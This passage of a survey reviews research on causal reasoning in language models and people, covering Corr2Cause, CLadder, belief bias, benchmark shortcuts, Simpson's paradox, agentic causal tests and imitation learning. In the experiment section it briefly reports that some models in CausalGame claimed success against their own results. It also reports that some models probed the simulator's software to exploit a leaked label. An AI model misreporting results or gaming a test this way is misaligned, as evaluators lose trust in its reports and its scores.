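F1 has a weakness too, because it favours models that call claims valid too often. GPT-3 Curie scored higher than random guessing on F1 by calling every claim valid. GPT-4 did a little better, but only 21% of the claims it called valid really were. GPT-3 Ada rejected every claim. So these models did not share one human-like bias towards seeing causes, and Jin and colleagues compared them with random guessing, not with people.

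After training on more than 200,000 similar items, RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, got the best score, 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues paraphrased the claims, and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. With the new names, it did worst on claims about indirect causes.

Neither change affects the right answer, but the model did worse when the wording changed, so it must have relied partly on wording. It still did much better than the untrained models, so it had probably also learned something about the correlations.

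### Reasoning models and newer results

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) guided models through the solution with a series of questions that followed the steps of the PC algorithm. This improved the scores of five models, and the improvement persisted with paraphrasing and new variable names.

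Reasoning models made a bigger difference. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a single prompt that listed the main steps of the algorithm, and the model scored 66.3. When they split the work into four prompts, with a small program passing each result to the next prompt, the score rose to 83.8.

o3-mini built the graph almost perfectly, but had more trouble deciding whether a claim held in every version of the graph that fitted the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 1.00 for finding the links, 0.99 for finding common effects, 0.95 for adding the remaining arrows and 0.84 for judging the claim. Llama 3.3, an older kind of model, had trouble at the first stage. It often kept a link until the text gave several reasons to remove it, although one is enough.

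The table shows how much different kinds of help have improved F1 scores. The last two rows are from 2026.

| Model | Without the help | With it | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32.7 | 48.3 | Writing out a graph first |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | Four prompts instead of one |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 | Four prompts instead of one |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.3 | 47.7 | Training on other causal questions |
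| GLM-5.1 | 34.2 | 93.2 | A program that asks smaller questions |

The scores without help are not directly comparable. The prompt for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 already described the algorithm, whereas Sun, Nogueira and Silva (*Structured Thinking Matters*, 2025) told Qwen3-32B to answer only yes or no.

The Qwen3-4B result comes from Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*. They trained the model on 66,603 causal questions, most of which gave the graph and asked for a probability. None of the questions came from Corr2Cause, so the gain is better evidence of a general skill than RoBERTa's score of 94.7. The trained model also beat Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size, without this training.

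The highest score in the table is harder to interpret. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) had GLM-5.1 propose several possible graphs. A separate program then asked the model questions such as whether D would change if someone set the value of A, choosing questions whose answers differed between the graphs. After each answer, the program gave more weight to the graphs consistent with that answer, stopping when one graph clearly outweighed the others or after 20 rounds.

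Roy and Parbhoo describe the model's answers as evidence about interventions, but no one carried out an intervention, and the model had only the original list of correlations. If three graphs fit that list, asking the model more questions cannot reveal which is true. The improvement more likely came from dividing the problem into small steps and using a program to track them, as in the 2025 study.

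They also offer a proof that ordinary training and prompting cannot solve such problems. The proof covers models that judge answers by a fixed measure of similarity, which probably doesn't describe a model that writes out its reasoning. Their main example is also mistaken. They say A → B → C and A ← B → C need opposite answers, but the two graphs imply the same correlations, so Corr2Cause gives them the same answer. They built a larger test with up to 24 variables, but every claim in it is invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would get a perfect score.

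There seem to be no published Corr2Cause scores for the strongest models of 2026. These models would probably do well, since o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, already made few mistakes in building the graph. A high score would be stronger evidence of causal reasoning on a test that models could not solve from wording alone. *CausalFlip* is meant to be such a test. It pairs questions that are worded alike but have opposite answers, and puts one of each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that answers each test question as it would the similar training question will get it wrong.

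## Causal questions with familiar, strange and meaningless names

The variables in Corr2Cause are letters, so people have no prior beliefs about whether A causes B. Most real causal questions are about things like vaccines or smoking, which people already have beliefs about and which appear often in language models' training data. Prior beliefs can lead to the right answer without any reasoning if they are correct, and can override good reasoning if they are false. To separate the effects of belief and reasoning, researchers ask the same question with familiar names, strange names and invented words.

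### Belief bias

Suppose that all students read and that some readers write essays. Many people agree that some students must therefore write essays. If instead some readers are professors, far fewer people agree that some students must be professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, explain belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment they cite, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. People also sometimes reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect is weaker.

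Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments and gave them to people and to several early language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. People and every model did better when belief and logic led to the same answer. The main error for both was accepting a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. Arguments that people found hard were often hard for the models too, and the models tended to be less confident about the ones that took people longest.

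The models resembled people less closely on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about cards. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over D and 7, but people often choose D and 3, the cards named in the rule. The models made that mistake less often than people did, but more often chose a card like F, which cannot break the rule.

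Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the models' bias. The models may have copied bad inferences from human writing. Or people and models may both have learned that believable statements are usually true, an assumption that helps people in daily life and helps models predict text. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, and both could be right.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models and compared their accuracy when belief and logic agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 47 points for the worst. The large gaps may have little to do with belief, because half of the arguments used invented words and the researchers grouped those conclusions with the unbelievable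 ones. A program that rejected every argument, whatever its content, would therefore show a gap of 52 points.

Asking a model to reason step by step does not always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often wrote steps that looked logical but ended in the believable answer. Training a model to reason may help more. *DERELAB* (2026) tested a related bias, the tendency to stick to an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 comparisons, but Qwen3-32B showed much less of it in its reasoning mode.

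### CLadder

Zhijing Jin, lead author of the Corr2Cause study, and a different group of colleagues released a test called CLadder in 2023. It covers the three levels of Pearl's "ladder of causation". *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) counts 10,112 yes-or-no questions, of which 3,160 are about seeing, 3,160 about doing and 3,792 about imagining otherwise. A program writes them all. It starts from a causal graph with probabilities, calculates the answer to a question about that graph, and uses a template to turn the question into English (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025).

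Some of the questions use ordinary names. Others replace one variable with something unrelated so that, for example, ear shape affects tar in the lungs. A third group uses invented words, as in "zory affects gwet".

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, print an item about a drug trial in which "having a sister" seems to have replaced "taking the drug":

| | Has a sister | Has low cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
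| Not assigned the drug | 48% | 71% |
| Assigned the drug | 8% | 76% |

The question is whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol. One can answer it as follows:

1. In the usual graph for such a trial, assignment → sister → low cholesterol, and something unobserved affects both having a sister and cholesterol.
2. This hidden confounder rules out a simple comparison of patients with and without sisters. The adjustment formula does not help either, because nobody measured the confounder.
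3. Assignment can affect cholesterol only by changing who has a sister. If having a sister changes the chance of low cholesterol by e, then 0.76 − 0.71 = e × (0.08 − 0.48).
4. So e = 0.05 / (−0.40) = −0.125.

In this example, having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 points, so the answer is no. Step 3 assumes that the average effect does not depend on the hidden confounder. Someone who ignored the numbers would probably also say no, but for the wrong reason, because they would be relying on their belief that it is absurd for a sister to improve anyone's cholesterol.

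GPT-4 got about 62% of CLadder right in 2023, where guessing would score about 50%. Prompting it to identify the graph and the type of question before answering raised this to 70%. Vamosi and Forkert later ran two small reasoning models on the full test. Qwen3-32B got 84% right and a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 78%. Both did worst on the counterfactual questions, at 72% and 68%. When the two models criticised each other's answers, their overall scores rose to 89% and 87%.

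### Replacing the names with X1 and X2

A model that works from the graph and the probabilities should not be affected by what the variables are called. Yu and Zhou tested this by replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2. They used five small models and nine larger ones whose weights anyone can download.

| Models and questions | Original names | X1, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, seeing | 50.8% | 51.2% |
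| Small models, doing | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Small models, imagining otherwise | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| Larger models, doing | 64.2% | 57.5% |

With the new names, accuracy on questions about interventions fell by 7.6 points in the small models and 6.7 in the larger ones. The small models lost most on topics where people have firm beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). The new names made no difference on items that already used invented words. Yu and Zhou conclude that there is little evidence that models like these reason causally once the familiar words are removed.

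The models relied on familiar words to some extent, but the test gave them little chance to do anything else. They had to answer yes or no at once, without writing out any steps, and few people could solve the sister problem that way. Even with the original names, the small models averaged under 55% on seven of the ten types of question, which is so close to chance that their scores could hardly fall further. With the invented words, Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every intervention question, so changing the names could hardly have made it worse.

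The renaming also damaged some questions. The one about sisters became "Will X3 a sister increase the chance of low X2?" Qwen2.5-14B had correctly answered no to the original with 99% confidence, but it answered yes to the new version with 55% confidence. Yu and Zhou think the model had relied on how implausible the original was. That may be right, but the new sentence is also ungrammatical. In another printed item, freckles are X3 in the list of probabilities, but the question is about X2. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar cannot explain the overall result, partly because the fall disappeared with invented words. But an invented noun is easier to replace without breaking the grammar than a phrase like "having a sister", so that comparison does not rule out bad grammar as the explanation.

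DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

The larger models also lost about 30 points on CRASS and about 18 on e-CARE, two tests of everyday causal knowledge, when Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. The questions depend on what the nouns mean, so people would surely do worse too.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2024) used unfamiliar topics instead of unfamiliar names. Its causal questions were based on news published after 1 January 2024, later than the training text of the four models tested. All four did much worse than on older tests. Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were recalling causal facts, but the new questions may just have been harder.

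### Shortcuts in the questions

Recent reasoning models do far better on CLadder, and the names hardly affect them. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, report these scores for GPT-5.5 with reasoning:

| Version of CLadder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Easy" questions | 94.2% |
| "Hard" questions, with the direction of the effects reversed | 94.5% |
| Strange names | 95.2% |
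| Invented words | 94.1% |

This is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 does not depend on familiar words or believable effects. Clarke and colleagues still doubt that such models reason causally, because they found that the answers can be reached without causal reasoning.

Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer to almost every question about the average effect of an intervention, even when the item lists as many as seven probabilities. In a typical item, the alarm rings on 42% of occasions for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee will make it more likely to ring. This shortcut fails on the sister problem, where the probability of low cholesterol rises from 71% to 76% but the correct answer is no.

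Another shortcut works on collider questions. Vamosi and Forkert give an example in which talent and effort each help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The question is whether talent affects effort. It doesn't, because the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students. But CLadder's program ignores the correlation and answers no whenever the wording is "does X affect Y" and yes whenever it is "does X not affect Y".

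To test how well the questions could be answered from such patterns alone, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new ones and trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it only surface features, such as the length of the question, a few of the probabilities and whether certain words appeared.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
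|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Overall probability of an outcome | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| Collider | 100% | 73% | 70% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 49% | 72% | 93% |
| All ten types | 87% | 84% | 94% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on eight of the ten types. The random forest, which cannot reason about causes, did not score much lower overall. Language models can learn the patterns too. Four older or smaller models scored 52% to 64% before training on CLadder questions, and all four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 of them and above 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023, so the newest models may well have seen many of its questions.

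Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal calculation needs. Without the graph and other background, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy. Without some or all of the probabilities, nobody could calculate the answer, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that high scores most likely come from patterns the models learned in training.

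The results do not fully support that conclusion. A reader who knows the subject can often guess the graph from the names, or from which probabilities the question supplies. The scores without probabilities show that the questions leak their answers, but a model that exploits the leak when it has no numbers may still calculate when it has them. The scores by type also count against the explanation. The collider shortcut is the easiest, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of those questions right, so it evidently did not use the shortcut consistently. It did very well on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest did no better than guessing.

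Other results support Clarke and colleagues more clearly, at least for models that answer without reasoning. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but was almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with other names, it was right 8% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues also ran a similar test, CounterBench, and every leading model scored about 50%. But Dai and colleagues report scores of 66% to 70% on the same test for three small Qwen3 models, which are probably not better at causal reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Clarke and colleagues' prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have lowered the scores. Dai and colleagues also found some CounterBench questions ambiguous, because "Blaf causes Ziklo" need not mean that Blaf always produces Ziklo.

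### When the simple calculation is also correct

Sometimes a shortcut is the right method. If nothing affects both coffee and the alarm, comparing 42% with 66% gives the true effect of drinking coffee, so observational data is enough to answer a question about intervening.

Dai and colleagues had to deal with this when they built UniCo, the collection of causal questions on which they trained Qwen3-4B and two other small models. To check a question about an intervention, they delete every arrow that leaves the cause in the graph. If no open path still joins the cause to the outcome, then P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X), and ordinary conditional probabilities give the answer. In the ice cream example, heat still joins sales to drowning, so the question needs a causal calculation. Before any filtering, 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions their program produced needed only a calculation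 from a lower level.

Such questions were much easier for models. On questions about the average effect of an intervention, Qwen3-8B got 49% right when the simpler calculation was enough and 18% when it was not. The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of either score. Dai and colleagues filtered the collection until the share of easy questions fell to 37.9%. The 57.9% figure is for their own randomly generated graphs, not CLadder, but any test that draws its graphs at random could have the same problem.

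*CausalFlip* tests directly whether models rely on wording or on causal structure. It pairs similar questions that have opposite answers, and puts one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. In one pair, the questions are whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no) and whether the monsoon causes both (yes). Other pairs use the same wording with the answers reversed, so the phrasing of a question does not reveal its answer.

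The researchers trained a small Llama model in several ways. When trained on answers alone, it got 52% to 66% of the test questions right, depending on the causal structure. When also trained on reasoning steps, it got 69% to 89%. A model that only repeated the answer to the most similar training question would have scored close to zero, so even the model trained on answers alone was doing something else. The researchers nonetheless attribute its lower scores to matching words.

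Models trained on steps could still be distracted. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the steps in training, accuracy fell by 16 points on average, compared with 9 points for a method that gradually stops training the model to write the steps out. *CausalFlip* does not state its graphs, so a model also has to know, for example, that umbrellas do not cause traffic jams. Errors may therefore come from missing knowledge as well as bad reasoning.

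### What a high score shows

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the graph and the numbers. A high score therefore shows, at best, that a model can calculate the answer once somebody else has made the causal assumptions. In the ice cream example, the council had to realise that hot weather might explain both sales and drownings. That was harder than the arithmetic, and CLadder does not test it.

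A perfect score on CLadder would be suspicious, because some of the official answers are wrong. Dai and colleagues checked 50 of its questions and found that five were ambiguous, two lacked necessary information and one had the wrong answer. In the question with the wrong answer, "zuph" has a probability of 52%, and "uvzi" has a probability of 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The overall probability of uvzi is therefore 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, yet the official answer is that uvzi is more likely than not. A model could give that answer only by making a mistake or by having learned it.

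The best models probably carry out many of the calculations. GPT-5.5 did equally well with familiar, strange and invented names. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's score from 76% to 92%, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised patterns in the wording. But we cannot tell from an overall score how many answers came from calculation, because shortcuts alone can reach 87%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program that generates a test private, or at least comparing each model with a simple program trained on the public questions. Researchers could also select questions like the one about sisters, where the first two numbers suggest the wrong answer, and use invented words so that prior beliefs don't reveal the right one. Giving people the same questions would also show whether they rely on familiar names more than the newest models do, as research on belief bias suggests.

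## Simpson's paradox and other traps in data

People who analyse real data, unlike a model answering CLadder questions, must decide for themselves which variables matter and how they are connected, and a wrong decision can reverse the conclusion.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

A well-known medical dataset compares two treatments in 700 patients with kidney stones. The table shows how often each one succeeded.

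| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A did better with small stones and with large ones, but B did better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

It happened because the treatments had different mixes of patients. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of A's patients had them, compared with 23% of B's. Stone size is therefore a confounder. The adjustment formula from the ice cream example corrects for this by giving both treatments the same mix. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the success rates become:

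- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78

Treatment A now leads 83% to 78%, and it is better if nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

Ignoring a confounder can lead to dangerous conclusions. *Estimating causal strength* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2001) describes a study of 1,314 women in the north of England in which smokers seemed to live longer than non-smokers. The smokers were younger on average when the study began.

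### The same numbers with the opposite answer

Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute the paradox to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly spread between the groups. That explains the reversal in the kidney stone data, but a reversal can also occur without any confounder.

Suppose that the table instead describes two drugs for preventing heart attacks, randomly assigned to 350 people each. Success means avoiding a heart attack. The first row shows people whose blood pressure was low after treatment, and the second shows people whose blood pressure was high. Drug B left 270 people with low blood pressure, and drug A only 87. B is the better drug, because 83% of the people who took it avoided a heart attack, compared with 78% for A. Adjusting for blood pressure would wrongly favour A, because comparing people whose blood pressure ended up the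 same leaves out B's main benefit, which is lowering blood pressure.

The two cases have the same numbers but different causal graphs, as in the story where selling ice cream warmed the air. Stone size affected the choice of treatment, whereas the drug affects blood pressure. For this reason, Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, warns against using statistical criteria to guide a causal analysis.

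Waldmann and Hagmayer also advise against dividing people up by irrelevant variables, such as roller-skating skill, because someone who tries enough divisions can produce almost any pattern.

Sometimes the overall figures and the subgroup figures are both useful, but for different questions. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men to graduate school. The gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The departmental figures are the right ones for judging whether departments treated women unfairly. But a reviewer pointed out to Waldmann and Hagmayer that an administration could have deliberately set high standards in the departments women preferred, and only the overall figures would show the effect.

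### Whether people notice the third variable

Waldmann and Hagmayer gave 36 students a list of 80 samples of tropical fruit and asked whether irradiation had improved the fruit. Overall, 40% of the irradiated samples were good, compared with 20% of the others, but within each half of the list the irradiated samples did worse. On a scale from −10 (strong harm) to +10 (strong improvement), students who read that the halves contained different types of fruit averaged −4.3. Those who read that a different investigator had tested each half averaged +5.2, about the same as students who heard nothing about groups. People can evidently draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they think the variable that separates the groups affects the outcome.

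This experiment made the third variable easy to use. Each type of fruit had its own page, and the instructions said that irradiation would probably affect the two types differently. In a second experiment, 40 students turned over cards for 80 patients one at a time and could not take notes. A medicine seemed to help overall but made no difference among men or among women. Students gave it a low average rating (1.6 out of 10) only when they had both read that it might affect the sexes differently and seen the cards sorted by sex. Otherwise, the averages were between 3.6 and 4.9.

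In a third experiment, 96 students with no training in statistics received a causal graph. They rated the cause as weaker when the third variable was a rival cause (3.3 out of 10) than when it was an effect or an earlier step in a chain (5.6 to 6.7). The correct rating with a rival cause was zero, so they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

The students trusted the stated graph. In the fruit experiment, the samples had supposedly been assigned to the two investigators at random, yet one investigator had 36 of the 40 irradiated samples, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Nobody in any of the three experiments noticed that the data contained a paradox.

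In other experiments, people were less able to use the third variable. Fiedler, Walther and colleagues (2003), in *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference*, showed people figures in which women were less successful than men overall but more successful at each of two universities. In five experiments, even highly motivated participants wrongly concluded that women also did worse at each university. Participants did better in three later experiments, which drew more attention to the universities and added information about the order of events.

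*A Collective Approach to Inductive Inference & Causal Reasoning Using Simpson's Paradox* (Ermark, Kutzner and Fiedler, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between two heart drugs after reading two articles, one with overall figures and one with figures for subgroups. The third variable, which defined the subgroups, was either blood pressure, which the drugs changed, or family predisposition, which they could not change. The 99 people who worked alone did no better than chance, while 31 groups of three did better. Discussion may not have been the reason, because in a second study groups did no better than a majority vote of their members' earlier answers. People did better with blood pressure, but in that version they could succeed by reading only the overall figures.

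### Five tests for models

Language models increasingly do this kind of analysis, and in five recent tests they have to choose the method themselves. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a test built from invented datasets that contain traps such as Simpson's paradox. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses 174 questions from published studies and textbooks, with the real data for each. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) uses a program that generates stories with matching data.

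The other two tests let the model experiment. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it designs drones and sends them on missions. In the main part of ACED-Bench, described in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), it has to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre.

| Test | Hidden from the model | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPitfalls | Hints about the trap, in the harder versions | GPT-4o awards points from a marking scheme | o4-mini, 43% of points |
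| CausalReasoningBenchmark | The research design in the reference answer | Separate checks of the design and the estimate | GPT-5.3, the only model tested, 38% of designs fully right |
| CausalDS | The program's causal model and the true values of some variables | Automatic, with credit for saying that the data cannot settle a question | GPT-6 Astra, 96% on right-or-wrong tasks |
| CausalGame | The causal model and every drone that was lost | Survival of 1,000 drones, and marks for a written explanation | Claude Opus 4.5, 68% survival (the optimum is 78–85%) |
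| ACED-Bench, repair tasks | The causal model and the true measure of success | Both the repair and the explanation must pass | GPT-6 Astra, 43% of systems |

### Choosing a design and doing the sums

A model can fail these tests by choosing an invalid comparison or by calculating a valid one badly. Models made both mistakes in CausalPitfalls. In one version, they had to answer from more than 500 rows of data without running code. When they could write code, GPT-4.1's score on confounding and selection rose from 17% to 47%, so much of its difficulty had been with calculation.

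Even with code, o4-mini scored 57% on questions that gave the most help, such as by naming the confounder, but only 33% on questions with no hints. The marking scheme may exaggerate this gap, because full marks on Simpson's paradox required the model to state that the overall figures were misleading, and a model that adjusted correctly might not have mentioned this unless asked. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

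Sawarni and colleagues assess the choice of study design separately from the calculation of the estimate. GPT-5.3 could run code, and half of its estimates were within 13.5% of the reference answer. It chose the right general type of design for 81% of the questions but got every detail of the design right for only 38%. They conclude that these details are the main difficulty.

Some of those details matter a great deal. In 42 cases GPT-5.3 left out variables it needed to adjust for, and in 10 it adjusted for variables it should have left alone, such as effects of the treatment. Another question was whether having more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Families with many girls may also differ in other ways, so the original researchers used the fact that the sex of a man's next-younger sibling is close to random. GPT-5.3 missed this and chose a design that relied only on adjusting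 for other variables.

Other errors were less serious. In 28 cases GPT-5.3 gave the wrong technical name to the effect it was estimating, which does not necessarily change the calculation. In 24 it treated an observational study as a randomised trial, but all 24 used versions of the same study, about home visits to families with babies. The 38% figure therefore probably understates GPT-5.3's ability to design studies.

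CausalDS also shows that a model can do well at one of the two skills without doing well at the other. GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.3 on right-or-wrong tasks (81% against 73%), but its typical numerical error was almost three times as large. GPT-6 Astra did well on both. Some of these tasks can't be answered from the data. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly by how easily water passes through their soil. This also affects erosion, but nobody has measured it, so simply comparing irrigated fields with dry ones would be misleading. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96% shows that a current model can usually recognise such limits when the situation is clearly described, though each run included only 34 right-or-wrong tasks.

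### Experimenting on a hidden system

In CausalGame, the model divides protection among seven parts of a drone and can test 200 drones in up to ten batches. It gets damage data only from the drones that return. In some versions, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the survivors tend to have damaged antennas. A designer who ignores this selection will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones.

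None of the 30 models reasoned reliably about such traps. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written explanation, so most of the successful designs probably came from trial and error. Models also explored too few designs and moved away from good ones they had found. In 39 sessions, they claimed success even though their own test results fell well short of the target.

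The newer models in ACED-Bench handled selection better. Each failing system has about 25 controls, and the model can run 15 experiments. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair for 56% of the systems whose records were distorted by selection, slightly above its overall rate of 53%. It repaired only 6% of systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the problem. Yet it repaired 61% of systems in which two controls worked mainly in combination, so the need for two controls doesn't fully explain the low rate. It may have stopped looking once one repair had helped, or it may have run out of experiments.

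GPT-6 Astra tested a useful control in the right direction in about 90% of its investigations, but it tried a repair that worked in only half of them. In the rest, its attempts mostly lacked a second control or the right dose. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra. Correlations are evidently useful for deciding what to test first, even when they are a poor basis for a final decision.

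A separate set of questions in ACED-Bench specifies which comparison or decision matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% of the main questions right but repaired almost none of the failing systems. Like the students with a diagram, it did much better when someone else had framed the problem.

### Which of these mistakes people make

Several of the models' errors resemble human ones. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students often failed to adjust for a rival cause, as GPT-5.3 did. Limited memory also hinders both. The students struggled when the cards were unsorted and they could not take notes. Models in ACED-Bench normally see only their latest result and their notes, and giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its score from 41% to 56%. Both may also stop testing too soon, since the adults who failed to work out the blicket machine also seem to have run fewer tests.

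Names can also sway models, as believable conclusions sway people. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it healthy or harmful according to its name, whatever the data showed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it healthy every time. All three were therefore right only half the time.

Other errors look less human. GPT-5.3 may have mistaken the home-visit study for a randomised trial because the question contained the word "assignment". Some models in CausalGame probed the simulator's software and worked out the hidden scenario from a label that its designers had accidentally exposed. This raised survival by 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials, and the designers later fixed the leak.

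None of the five papers reports how people perform on the same tasks. In CausalPitfalls, three doctoral students in statistics marked answers but did not attempt the questions. CausalReasoningBenchmark takes its reference answers from experts but does not show how often a second expert would choose the same design. Professional researchers can disagree even about simple data. In one test, Du and colleagues used real figures on Dutch research grants, and every model wrongly found either gender bias or Simpson's paradox in them. The researchers who first published those figures had also concluded that gender contributed to success.

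The human experiments used much smaller problems and often stated the causal graph, so their results can't serve as a baseline. Researchers could easily give models the fruit experiment, with a new story and new numbers, and see whether the models' answers change with the role of the third variable, as the students' did.

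## The driver that learned from the brake light: what observation can teach

Engineers often train self-driving cars and robots by imitation learning. They record what an expert sees and does, and train a network to predict the expert's action from the same view. The recordings don't show what made the expert take each action, so the network has to separate the causes from everything else in view.

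*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a network whose input images show both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the expert brakes, so it predicts braking very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on instead of when someone is in the road. A second network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. It has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

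```
pedestrian ahead  →  expert brakes  →  brake light comes on
       ↓
pedestrian still ahead  →  expert keeps braking
```

The light and the later braking correlate because the pedestrian, a confounder, causes both. The light does not cause the expert to brake.

The wrong rule can do well on recordings. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, the expert brakes in frames 41 to 60, and the brake light lags the braking by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frame 41, when it misses the start of the braking, and in frame 61, when it brakes for too long. It is 98% accurate, and it would do as well on new recordings of the expert. On the road, however, the network's own braking controls the light. The light is off at the start, and because only braking turns it on, the car never brakes.

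The pedestrian is visible, so a network could in principle learn the right rule from the same pictures. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the road hazard as a hidden confounder, which makes the problem harder. If an expert brakes for a siren that no camera records, covering the dashboard will not help the network find the cause.

### What the experiments measured

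De Haan and colleagues used the two drivers only as an illustration and ran their experiments on five simpler tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In each task, one network also received the expert's previous action as input, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen.

All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. But those that were given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

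De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. One network's input included the path the car had just taken.

| | Saw the car's past path | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

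The network with more information again predicted better and drove worse, though the number of collisions varied a lot. Wang and colleagues did not test whether it was copying its own past movements. Spencer and colleagues (2021) proposed that such failures happen because a network's small errors take it into situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger ones. Both explanations may be right, since a network that relies on the wrong cue will also end up in unfamiliar situations.

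### Acting and asking

De Haan and colleagues show why methods that infer causes from correlations, such as the PC algorithm, cannot separate irrelevant features like the brake light from real causes. The algorithm would look for features that still help to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. In the hill-climbing task, the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant feature shared 0.65. Once the past was known, all three figures fell below 0.03, because the past almost completely determines the present. The algorithm would conclude that none of the three was a cause, because the task violates its assumption of faithfulness.

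Their own remedy involves intervening:

1. Each of the n features in view may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs.
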